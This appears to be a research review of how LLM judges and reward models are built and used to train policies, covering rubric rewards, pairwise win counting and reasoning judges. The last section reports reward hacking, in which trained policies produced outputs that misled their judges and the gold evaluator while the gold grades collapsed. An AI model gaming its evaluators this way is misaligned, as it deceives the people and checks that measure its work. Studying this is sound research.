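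In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a program for a number sequence with separate rules for odd and even positions. Response 2 is correct, but Response 1 adds an extra term at odd positions, so it gives 11 instead of 8.

| Judgement | Response 1 (wrong) | Response 2 (correct) | Meta RM's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total of all three | 20 | 27 | |
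| Total of the two rated highest | 12 | 19 | |

The first judgement wrongly claims that both programs have a mistake in the odd rule. The meta RM rates this judgement very low, and leaving it out makes the correct response's lead proportionally larger.

Liu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because each set of criteria offers a different view of the responses. In this example, though, the criteria hardly vary. All three judgements give 40% of the weight to calculating the sequence correctly and 20% to the starting cases. The scores differ because the model checks the code differently each time.

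### More judgements or a larger model

| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, average of the four tests | Sum of scores | Sum after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judgement | 67.9% | |
| 8 judgements | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 judgements | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight judgements. The single judgement in the table is a weak baseline, because the model sampled its words at random to make the judgements differ. When the model always picks the most probable word instead, a single judgement averages 69.9%. Using 32 judgements adds only 1.1 points to that, and filtering adds another 1.8.

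On RewardBench, a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.4% with one judgement. The 27B model matched it with 32 judgements (88.5%) and beat it with eight filtered ones (89.8%). Liu and colleagues conclude that extra judgements can help more than extra parameters. But the comparison favours the smaller model, because the larger one had no reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 judgements. The 671B model also uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so one judgement from it takes far less computation than eight from the 27B model, and repeated sampling from the smaller model mainly saves memory.

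A scalar model trained from the same base on compatible data averaged 68.6%. It did worse than DeepSeek-GRM on RMB (57.9% against 69.0%) but better on PPE Correctness (66.7% against 59.8%). DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% on the coding part of PPE Correctness, no better than guessing, whereas judges usually do best on mathematics and code. It probably did badly because it comments on a solution without working one out. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 95.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM.

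### Rubrics as rewards

A judge that writes new criteria for every judgement is expensive to use in training. Liu and colleagues suggest writing the criteria ahead of time and storing them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took this approach. A strong model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from, and a judge then checks every response against the same rubric. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when response $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

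$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which cover common mistakes to avoid.

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to two invented responses. Response A quotes the patient's data, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Response B contains only a recommendation to give 150 mEq.

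| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says that the test results call for caution | 0.3 | no | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | no |
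| Reward | | 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 | 1.0 / 5.3 = 0.19 |

The dangerous response earns the higher reward because the dose is only one of the rubric's seven criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got better results overall by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10.

They used this version to train Qwen2.5 7B on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained model on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, which grades medical advice against rubrics written by doctors.

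| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctor-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

These results measure the trained policy, not static accuracy. Rubrics written without a reference answer raised the score by eight points, about as much as giving the judge a reference answer. Doctors' rubrics did no better than a model's when the model had a reference answer to work from. Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less. Rubrics that six different models wrote without reference answers led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. In a separate comparison, removing the importance categories raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so weighting criteria by importance didn't help.

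HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the test suits policies trained this way. More reassuringly, training with rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, by up to 7% relative to training with the judge's score alone.

### Criteria that make a judge worse

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that criteria written from the prompt alone can be worse than none. They tested two judges on JudgeBench and on human preferences from PPE.

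| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

On JudgeBench, judging with criteria written from the prompt alone was less accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. Ties may be part of the cause. Each criterion gets a yes or a no, and a response wins only if its total is higher, so generic criteria that both responses satisfy produce no winner.

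The method in the last row starts with eight sample responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The method drops any criterion that favours a response from Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's response is better. It also removes near-duplicates. It repeats these steps until it has rejected more than 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

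The last step prevents overlapping criteria from counting twice. Shen and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma \, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better response, and $\Sigma$ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. Suppose one criterion alone makes the fraction 0.09. A second, equally good criterion raises it to 0.18 if its errors are independent of the first's, but leaves it at 0.09 if it always makes the same errors. The method estimates $\Sigma$ from unlabelled responses and adjusts the weights to account for shared errors. GPT-4o scored 70.0% on JudgeBench with equal weights and 73.3% with the adjusted weights.

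Some of the gain on JudgeBench may come from the sample responses rather than the criteria. Many of its questions have a right answer, and GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair tested. Criteria based on a Gemini solution could therefore give GPT-4o information it lacked, as a reference answer would. Using only GPT-4o's own samples would test this.

Policies trained with the refined criteria earned up to 160% more reward than at the start, compared with 10 to 20% more for earlier rubric methods. The policies also improved on two separate tests, BiGGen Bench and the hard part of HealthBench. These results are better evidence than the reward, which can also rise because a policy has learned to exploit the judge.

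### Model-written and human-written criteria

*PanCanBench* (2026) graded 22 models' answers to questions about pancreatic cancer with both kinds of rubric. The model-written ones raised the average score by 17.9 points, but 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking, so a lenient rubric can still rank models well. Leniency is a bigger problem in training, because a GRPO group provides no signal when every response satisfies every criterion.

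Choosing between two responses to one prompt is harder than ranking models over many prompts. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Each judge evaluated each pair without criteria, with criteria it had written, and with the annotators' criteria.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
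|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge scored more than 20 points higher with human-written criteria than with its own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose difficult ones. In many pairs, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. The researchers included others because judge models had reasoned badly about them.

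Gemini 3 Flash scored about 57% no matter how many rubrics it sampled, but 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Most of the criteria they generated did not match any human criterion, though a criterion can be useful without matching one.

In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written criteria require the response to say so and to state which cases it covers. The model's criteria require particular programming tools and full coverage, so the judge rejects the honest response. In another example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written criteria reward asking for the rate, while the model's criteria reward a correct calculation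 from an invented rate.

Showing a model good examples may help it write rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that retrieving human rubrics for similar prompts made generated rubrics more like human ones, while versions that reasoned before writing did worse. But the paper mainly measured similarity in wording. *Rubricon* (2026) uses a more relevant test by checking whether a generated rubric ranks responses in the same order as an expert's rubric.

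### Training the criteria and the verdict on each one

DeepSeek-GRM's reward depends only on the final scores, so its criteria may have little effect on them. Two studies from November 2026 also train the intermediate steps. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEP-GRM, which writes criteria for a pair of responses, compares the responses on each one, allowing ties, and then picks a winner. Its training adds two signals to the usual reward for a correct verdict.

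The first signal improves the criteria. After the judge writes an evaluation, the same model recalculates the probability of each word, this time with a good reference rubric in its prompt. Training gives more weight to the words that the reference rubric makes more likely.

The second improves the verdict on each criterion. A separate 4B model compares the responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the other criteria or the judge's verdicts. The judge's extra reward is the share of its criteria on which its verdict matches the separate model's. Suppose the judge prefers response A on all four of its criteria, but the separate model prefers A on two, prefers B on one and calls one a tie. The extra reward is 0.5, whichever response is better overall. After training, the judge needs neither the reference rubric nor the separate model.

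The first three columns below come from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written feedback. The last is the 4B judge's average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Training | Right winner | Criteria consistent with human feedback | Right verdict on matching criteria | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% | 77.6% |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% | 78.3% |
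| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% | 78.9% |
| STEP-GRM without the criterion reward | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% | 78.6% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% | 79.7% |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the winner made it better at that but worse at both intermediate steps. It apparently began choosing a winner first and then writing criteria to match. Each added signal mainly improved the step it was meant for. The separate model's training mattered more than its size, since replacing it with an untrained 32B model lowered the benchmark average to 78.9%.

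In *RightDiff*, the judge lists the differences between the two responses, labels each as material or immaterial, and derives criteria from the material ones. It then compares the responses on each criterion and picks a winner. For the training examples, a larger model wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the full responses. This was meant to stop it from designing criteria around a response it already preferred, though the list still quoted parts of both.

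The reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the judge picks the right winner and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{align}}$ measures how much of a reference list of differences and criteria the judge recovers. A judge could game this by listing as many claims as possible, so the reward counts at most as many claims as the list has items. Each claim can also match only one item, so a vague claim can't get credit for several.

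| Reward, 8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right winner without matching evidence | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Winner only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Sum in place of product | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| No limit on claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| *RightDiff* | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

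Rewarding only the winner raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads an evaluator. We would expect this if the judge had learned shortcuts that work on easier pairs. But STEP-GRM's 4B judge gained 1.1 points on RM-Bench from the same kind of reward.

Both teams also used their 8B judges to choose preference pairs for training Qwen2.5 7B with DPO. The policy's average score on Arena-Hard and two AlpacaEval measures rose from 40.3% to 48.8% with STEP-GRM and 48.7% with *RightDiff*. With a Skywork scalar model, it rose to 47.1%. Neither team trained a policy with a version of its judge rewarded only for picking the winner, so it's unclear how much the intermediate training helped. Each team reports that its judge has the highest benchmark average among the models it lists, at 81.5% and 81.1% respectively. Neither list includes the Skywork-Reward-V2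 scalar model built on the same Qwen3 8B base, which averages about 88% on the same two benchmarks.

### Is writing criteria or applying them the weaker step?

*RubricBench* suggests that judges are worse at writing criteria than at applying them. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 39.6% of pairs with its own criteria and 17.5% with human criteria, so better criteria removed more than half of its errors. Some of the remaining errors come from applying the criteria badly. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that response B didn't provide one, but still chose B for its better explanation.

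DeepSeek-GRM's mistakes suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors from each benchmark and found that the criteria were mostly right but the critiques were often wrong, usually because the task involved counting, matching patterns or expert knowledge. Some of the errors may have been in the benchmark's labels. In one example, a user complains that a list of cryptocurrency prices is wrong. The judge preferred a response that admitted having no live data, but the benchmark's label marks a response that gave new prices as better.

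The strongest evidence that applying criteria is the problem comes from PPE Correctness, where giving DeepSeek-GRM the right answer raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6%. A judge needs to know which answer is correct to apply even the obvious criterion that a mathematics answer should be correct.

Judges seem to apply criteria better when they evaluate writing. In *R2-Write* (2026), three models used rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 100 creative and report-writing responses, and experts agreed with 90.3% of the evaluations. But the experts saw the evaluations first, and would probably have agreed less often if they had scored the responses independently.

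Whether a judge has more trouble writing criteria or applying them therefore depends on the task. When answers are either right or wrong, criteria are easy to write but hard to apply, so a judge benefits most from a reference answer or longer reasoning. When a prompt has unstated requirements, such as noticing that a request is impossible, the criterion is hard to think of but often easy to check. Human effort is probably best spent writing criteria for these prompts. In training, one such rubric can be used to grade every response to its prompt, just as a checked reference answer can.

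## Ranking-based rewards made from written preferences

Good criteria can help a judge choose between two responses, but GRPO needs a number for each response. That number usually comes from the probability the judge gives to the verdict word. *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction) argues that this method loses much of the judge's accuracy, so it counts each response's wins instead.

### Why an accurate judge can be a weak reward

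The researchers trained a scalar reward model and a pairwise reasoning judge on the same preference labels, both starting from Llama 3.2 3B. The judge was clearly better at picking the right response on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but hardly better as a reward. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the judge scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8% on Arena-Hard V2, compared with 30.5% and 7.0% when trained with the scalar model. The judge had also learned from the annotators' written feedback, which the scalar model never received. That may explain part of its lead in ranking, but it makes the small difference between the trained policies more surprising.

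For each prompt, the policy generated one extra response by always picking the most probable next word, and the judge compared every sampled response with that one. The reward was the probability the judge gave to the verdict word favouring the sampled response, much like GenRM's "Yes" score.

*RRC* attributes the weak results to the judge's reasoning. The judge has usually stated which response is better before it reaches the verdict word, so the probability of that word ends up near 0 or 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) likewise found that the verdict word only repeats a decision already made in the text, so its probability can't be used to tell how close the decision was.

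GRPO makes this worse because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge prefers all four sampled responses to the extra one, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.997. Their advantages are +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51, so differences of a thousandth have as much influence as real differences in quality.

The evidence for the collapse in the *RRC* experiments comes from a judge that grades one response at a time. After reasoning, 42.3% of its probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the collapse for pairwise verdicts on RewardBench. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before its verdict, the average standard deviation of its verdicts fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama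 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215.

### Counting wins

The remedy is to ignore the probabilities and have the judge compare every pair of sampled responses. Each response earns a reward in proportion to the number of comparisons it wins. The judge can also vote several times on each pair, and the majority vote decides the winner.

Here is an invented example with four responses and eight votes on each pair.

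| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 8–0 | A |
| A and B | 7–1 | A |
| B and D | 7–1 | B |
| B and C | 6–2 | B |
| C and D | 6–2 | C |
| A and C | 3–5 | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This cycle leaves all three with two wins. The method breaks the cycle by accepting verdicts in order of their margins, largest first, and dropping any that contradict those it has already accepted. The first five verdicts put A above B and B above C, so A must be above C, and the method drops C's 5–3 win over A. This overrides the fewest votes, five, while reversing either of the other two verdicts in the cycle would override six or seven. Each response's reward then depends on how many responses rank below it.

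| Response | Wins | Advantage from wins | Responses ranked below | Advantage after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | 2 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

The repair makes training lower the probability of C instead of raising it. Leaving the repair out lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.6 points with a 3B judge and 1.9 with an 8B judge.

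When every response is compared with every other, win counts don't reflect how much better one response is than another, although the researchers say they do. Without ties or cycles, four responses always earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however close they are in quality. The policy therefore gets a training signal from every prompt, even when the responses are equally good and the signal is just noise.

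A second version compares each sampled response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses, which a frozen reference policy writes before training. A response's reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats, so similar responses can earn equal rewards and a much better one can earn a much higher reward. Because the anchors are fixed, the standard stays the same as the policy improves. However, if the policy improves enough, every response will beat every anchor and earn the same reward, leaving no training signal.

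### What the anchors cost

The anchors are meant to save calls to the judge, but the paper's account of the savings contains an error. It gives the cost of comparing all pairs of $m$ responses as

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} = O(m \log m)$$

Comparing every pair of $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, which grows as $m^2$. Comparing each response with $n$ anchors takes $mn$ calls, which is fewer only if $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$. The main experiments used eight responses and eight anchors, so the anchors raised the number of calls from 28 to 64. With 16 responses and four anchors, they would have cut it from 120 to 64.

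The table gives results for a Llama 3.1 8B policy that reasons before it answers, trained with 8B evaluators. The call counts follow from the set-up. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard V2 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 27.4% | 6.4% | 55.4% |
| Scalar model | | 8.2 h | 33.2% | 7.4% | 52.7% |
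| Verdict probability | 8 | 10.5 h | 35.8% | 7.8% | 51.4% |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 8 | not reported | 35.1% | 8.0% | 52.9% |
| Wins over other samples | 28 | 13.2 h | 38.7% | 9.0% | 55.1% |
| Same, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 h | 40.0% | 10.4% | 57.3% |
| Wins over anchors | 64 | 10.6 h | 39.4% | 11.0% | 55.4% |
| Same, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 h | 41.3% | 11.2% | 56.9% |

The headline scores rise from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard V2. Only one of the two baselines uses reasoning, while both final results use anchors and eight votes. Most of the improvement comes from counting wins, since voting adds only 1.9 and 0.2 points to the anchor results.

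The training times are harder to interpret, because the anchor version made more than twice as many calls as the all-pairs version and still finished sooner. The researchers ran the judge in parallel with the policy updates, which could reduce the time it added to training but could not explain why the version with more calls finished first.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 graded the two chat tests, and the researchers used GPT-4o under the AlpacaEval 2 rules to choose each policy's best checkpoint, so those scores may be somewhat inflated. It is reassuring that tests with fixed answers also showed gains. On MATH-500, the policy scored 48.6% with anchors and voting, compared with 41.2% with verdict probabilities. On MMLU-Redux, much of the gain came from avoiding the four-point drop that training with verdict probabilities had caused.

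### What makes the comparisons useful

Win counting's gain is not explained by its extra calls to the judge. With 3B judges, the researchers gave the verdict-probability method as many calls as win counting, and it still scored lower on AlpacaEval 2. It reached 30.1% when they averaged the probabilities from repeated calls and 32.8% when they took a majority vote, compared with 36.4% for win counting.

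The collapse of the probabilities doesn't fully explain it either. Removing the judge's reasoning should restore much of their spread, but it changed the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard V2 scores by less than a point, though it may also have made the judge less accurate. The number of opponents is a more likely explanation. The verdict-probability method compares every response with the same opponent, so repeated calls only make that one result more certain, while win counting compares each response with several. Averaging verdict probabilities over the opponents used in win counting would test this, but the *RRC* experiments don't include it.

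*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested win counting by training Qwen3 8B with many kinds of reward, using the same judge throughout. Win counting averaged 61.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 54.8 for ordinary GRPO with pointwise scores and 56.1 for the best pointwise method. It used about eight times as many judge tokens. Replacing the win rates with plain ranks gave 61.5, so the size of the gaps between responses added almost nothing.

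This gain is less impressive because the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the benchmarks, and because the improvement over ordinary GRPO was very uneven. It was about 20 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares two responses as it did in training, but only 0.4 points on WildBench, where it grades responses one at a time. But in the *RRC* experiments, WildBench scores also improved by several points.

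Shen and colleagues also had the judge name a winner on each criterion of a rubric. Asking about all the criteria in one call raised the average to 62.2 and used slightly fewer tokens than ordinary win counting. Asking about each separately raised it to 63.0, but took 112 calls per prompt.

A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt. One knockout takes seven calls, and a response's reward is the sum of its wins over several knockouts, with the draw shuffled each time.

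| Reward | Calls per prompt | Training time | Score after one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise grades, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 h | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.3 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 h | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.3 |

These results don't establish that knockouts are better than comparing all pairs, because the researchers trained each version only once and the scores vary erratically. After a second pass through the data, the version with three knockouts had fallen to 47.8, while the version with four had risen to 55.0. Comparisons gave faster progress early on, but by this point a pointwise method that normalises each criterion separately had reached 50.7, level with all pairs at 50.6, using much less computation.

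### Using the whole distribution of grades

A judge that grades one response at a time assigns a probability to every possible grade. Suppose the most probable grade for each of two responses is 7 out of 9. For the first, the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and for the second they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most probable grades tie, but the mean grades are 7.2 and 6.7, so the first response ranks higher.

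Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the most probable verdict across four judges, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows results for single-response grading on RewardBench, with and without a brief explanation before the grade. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Explanation, most probable grade | Explanation, mean | No explanation, most probable grade | No explanation, mean |
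|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the difference comes from ties. Without explanations, Llama's most probable grades tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean chose the right response in 69% of those. The mean helps less after an explanation because the explanation narrows the distribution, leaving less information to use.

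Probabilities also help with order bias in pairwise judging. When Llama judged each pair in both orders, combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% on RewardBench, because disagreements became ties. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1%.

These results don't show that reasoning is bad for judges in general, because the explanations were short and none of the judges had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, as J1 had. Explanations also helped the smaller judges choose between two responses, raising Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with the mean grades, though doing so would take little compute because each response needs only one call.

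Finer rewards can still be overconfident. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that about 80% of the responses with a reward of 0.8 should be correct, even as the policy changes. Rewards that count a response's wins over other samples cannot meet this standard, because the best of four poor responses gets the same reward as the best of four good ones.

### CE-RM

Another way to avoid the extra computation of pairwise judging is to use comparisons only when training the judge, as J1's pointwise version does. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4B judge that grades each response separately. For each prompt, the judge writes criteria without seeing any response, then applies the same criteria to every response.

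In a preliminary test with a larger model, Qwen3-Max, sharing the criteria across responses gave higher accuracy than writing new ones for each response. The gain was 0.3 points on RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt, 1.0 on RewardBench 2, which has four, and 1.5 on RM-Bench, which has six. Criteria written from the prompt alone had done badly in *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, where judges could only answer yes or no to each one. The judge here gives grades in half-point steps and can adjust the total for anything the criteria missed.

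For each training pair, the judge writes four sets of criteria. Under each set, it evaluates the better response twice and the worse response twice, for a total of 4 sets of criteria and 16 evaluations. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of score comparisons in which the better response comes out ahead:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[s_j^{\text{better}} > s_k^{\text{worse}}\right]$$

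Here $n = 2$ is the number of evaluations of each response, and each $s$ is a score. If the better response scores 8 and 6.5 and the worse one 7 and 5, three of the four comparisons are correct, so the reward for the criteria is 0.75. The reward for each evaluation is the fraction of its comparisons that are correct, which is 1 for the score of 8 and 0.5 for the 6.5. GRPO then compares criteria only with other criteria, and evaluations only with others of the same response. *IRPM* (2026) also trains a pointwise judge by comparing groups of sampled scores.

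The reinforcement learning used only about 5,700 pairs, but choosing them took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues started with 80,000 pairs and kept those that the untrained 4B model often got wrong. They balanced these by task type, leaving about 12,000, and Qwen3-Max then wrote 18 evaluations of each to check its label. Before the reinforcement learning, the judge learned to imitate about 2,200 of Qwen3-Max's evaluations.

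The finished judge scored 74.6% on RewardBench 2 and 69.7% on PPE Correctness, two tests that resemble best-of-N selection. Averaging four scores raised these results to 76.3% and 75.0%. The pointwise 70B version of J1 had reached 65.0% on PPE Correctness without averaging. However, the 8B Skywork scalar model, which is missing from the comparison, scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2.

Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO for 250 steps, in groups of eight responses.

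| Reward | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard V2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard V2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B, a larger judge | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Same method without shared criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM 4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Sharing the criteria helped on all three tests, and it helped more than it had in the preliminary test of static accuracy. This makes sense because the differences between rewards in a group become unreliable when each response is scored against different criteria. The creative-writing score more than tripled, though an LLM judge assigned it.

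Hu and colleagues did not train a policy with a scalar model or with win counts, and the pointwise rewards that performed worse than win counts in other work came from judges without this training. A direct comparison could give pointwise grading and win counting a similar number of model calls, since grading eight responses four times each takes 32 and comparing every pair takes 28.

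## Two experiments that trained policies against reasoning judges

Judges such as J1 scored highly on fixed tests, but the *RRC* experiments showed that an advantage in ranking responses can mostly disappear when a judge supplies the reward. Two studies from 2026 directly tested whether a judge that reasons before its verdict trains a better policy than an answer-only judge, which gives only the verdict. One study found that reasoning judges trained much better policies, and the other found that they usually trained worse ones.

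Both studies use a strong model as the gold evaluator because people could not grade thousands of outputs from every stage of training. The gold evaluator labels responses, smaller judges learn from those labels and reward the policies, and the gold evaluator then grades the policies. A reward that keeps rising while the gold grade falls is a sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving at what the reward was meant to measure.

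### A gold evaluator that reasons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning effort, as the gold evaluator. It graded responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these grades.

The answer-only judges learned to output the grade directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its grades, and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

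$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here $s$ is the gold grade and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's. A judge that gives a 5 where the gold evaluator gave a 7 gets a reward of 0.95, and a judge that outputs no valid grade gets −1. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. The reasoning judges therefore learned mostly by imitation.

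The judges were then used to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the grades from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

With answer-only judges, most policies eventually received the maximum reward of 9, but every policy's gold grades had dropped badly by the end of training. Larger judges delayed the drop and let gold grades peak higher, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the drop. Penalizing the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point didn't help either, at any of the four penalty strengths tested.

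Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges earned higher gold grades as their reward rose, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to sustain such a rise. Policies trained with it reached a higher peak gold grade than those trained with the 1.7B answer-only judge, but their grades then declined.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the high scores came from outputs that misled the judges, including the gold evaluator. Reward hacking therefore occurred with both kinds of judge, but the gold grades revealed it only with the answer-only ones. The curves therefore don't show that a good enough reasoning judge prevents reward hacking.

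The problem extended to GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. GPT-4.1 grades Arena-Hard V2, and on that benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. The two Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark.

### Which features of the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the high gold grades. The table compares each judge's static agreement with the results of the policies trained against it. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on 738 held-out examples, where 100 means complete agreement with the gold evaluator and 0 means chance-level agreement.

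| Judge | Agreement with gold | Policies' gold grades |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | collapsed |
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | collapsed |
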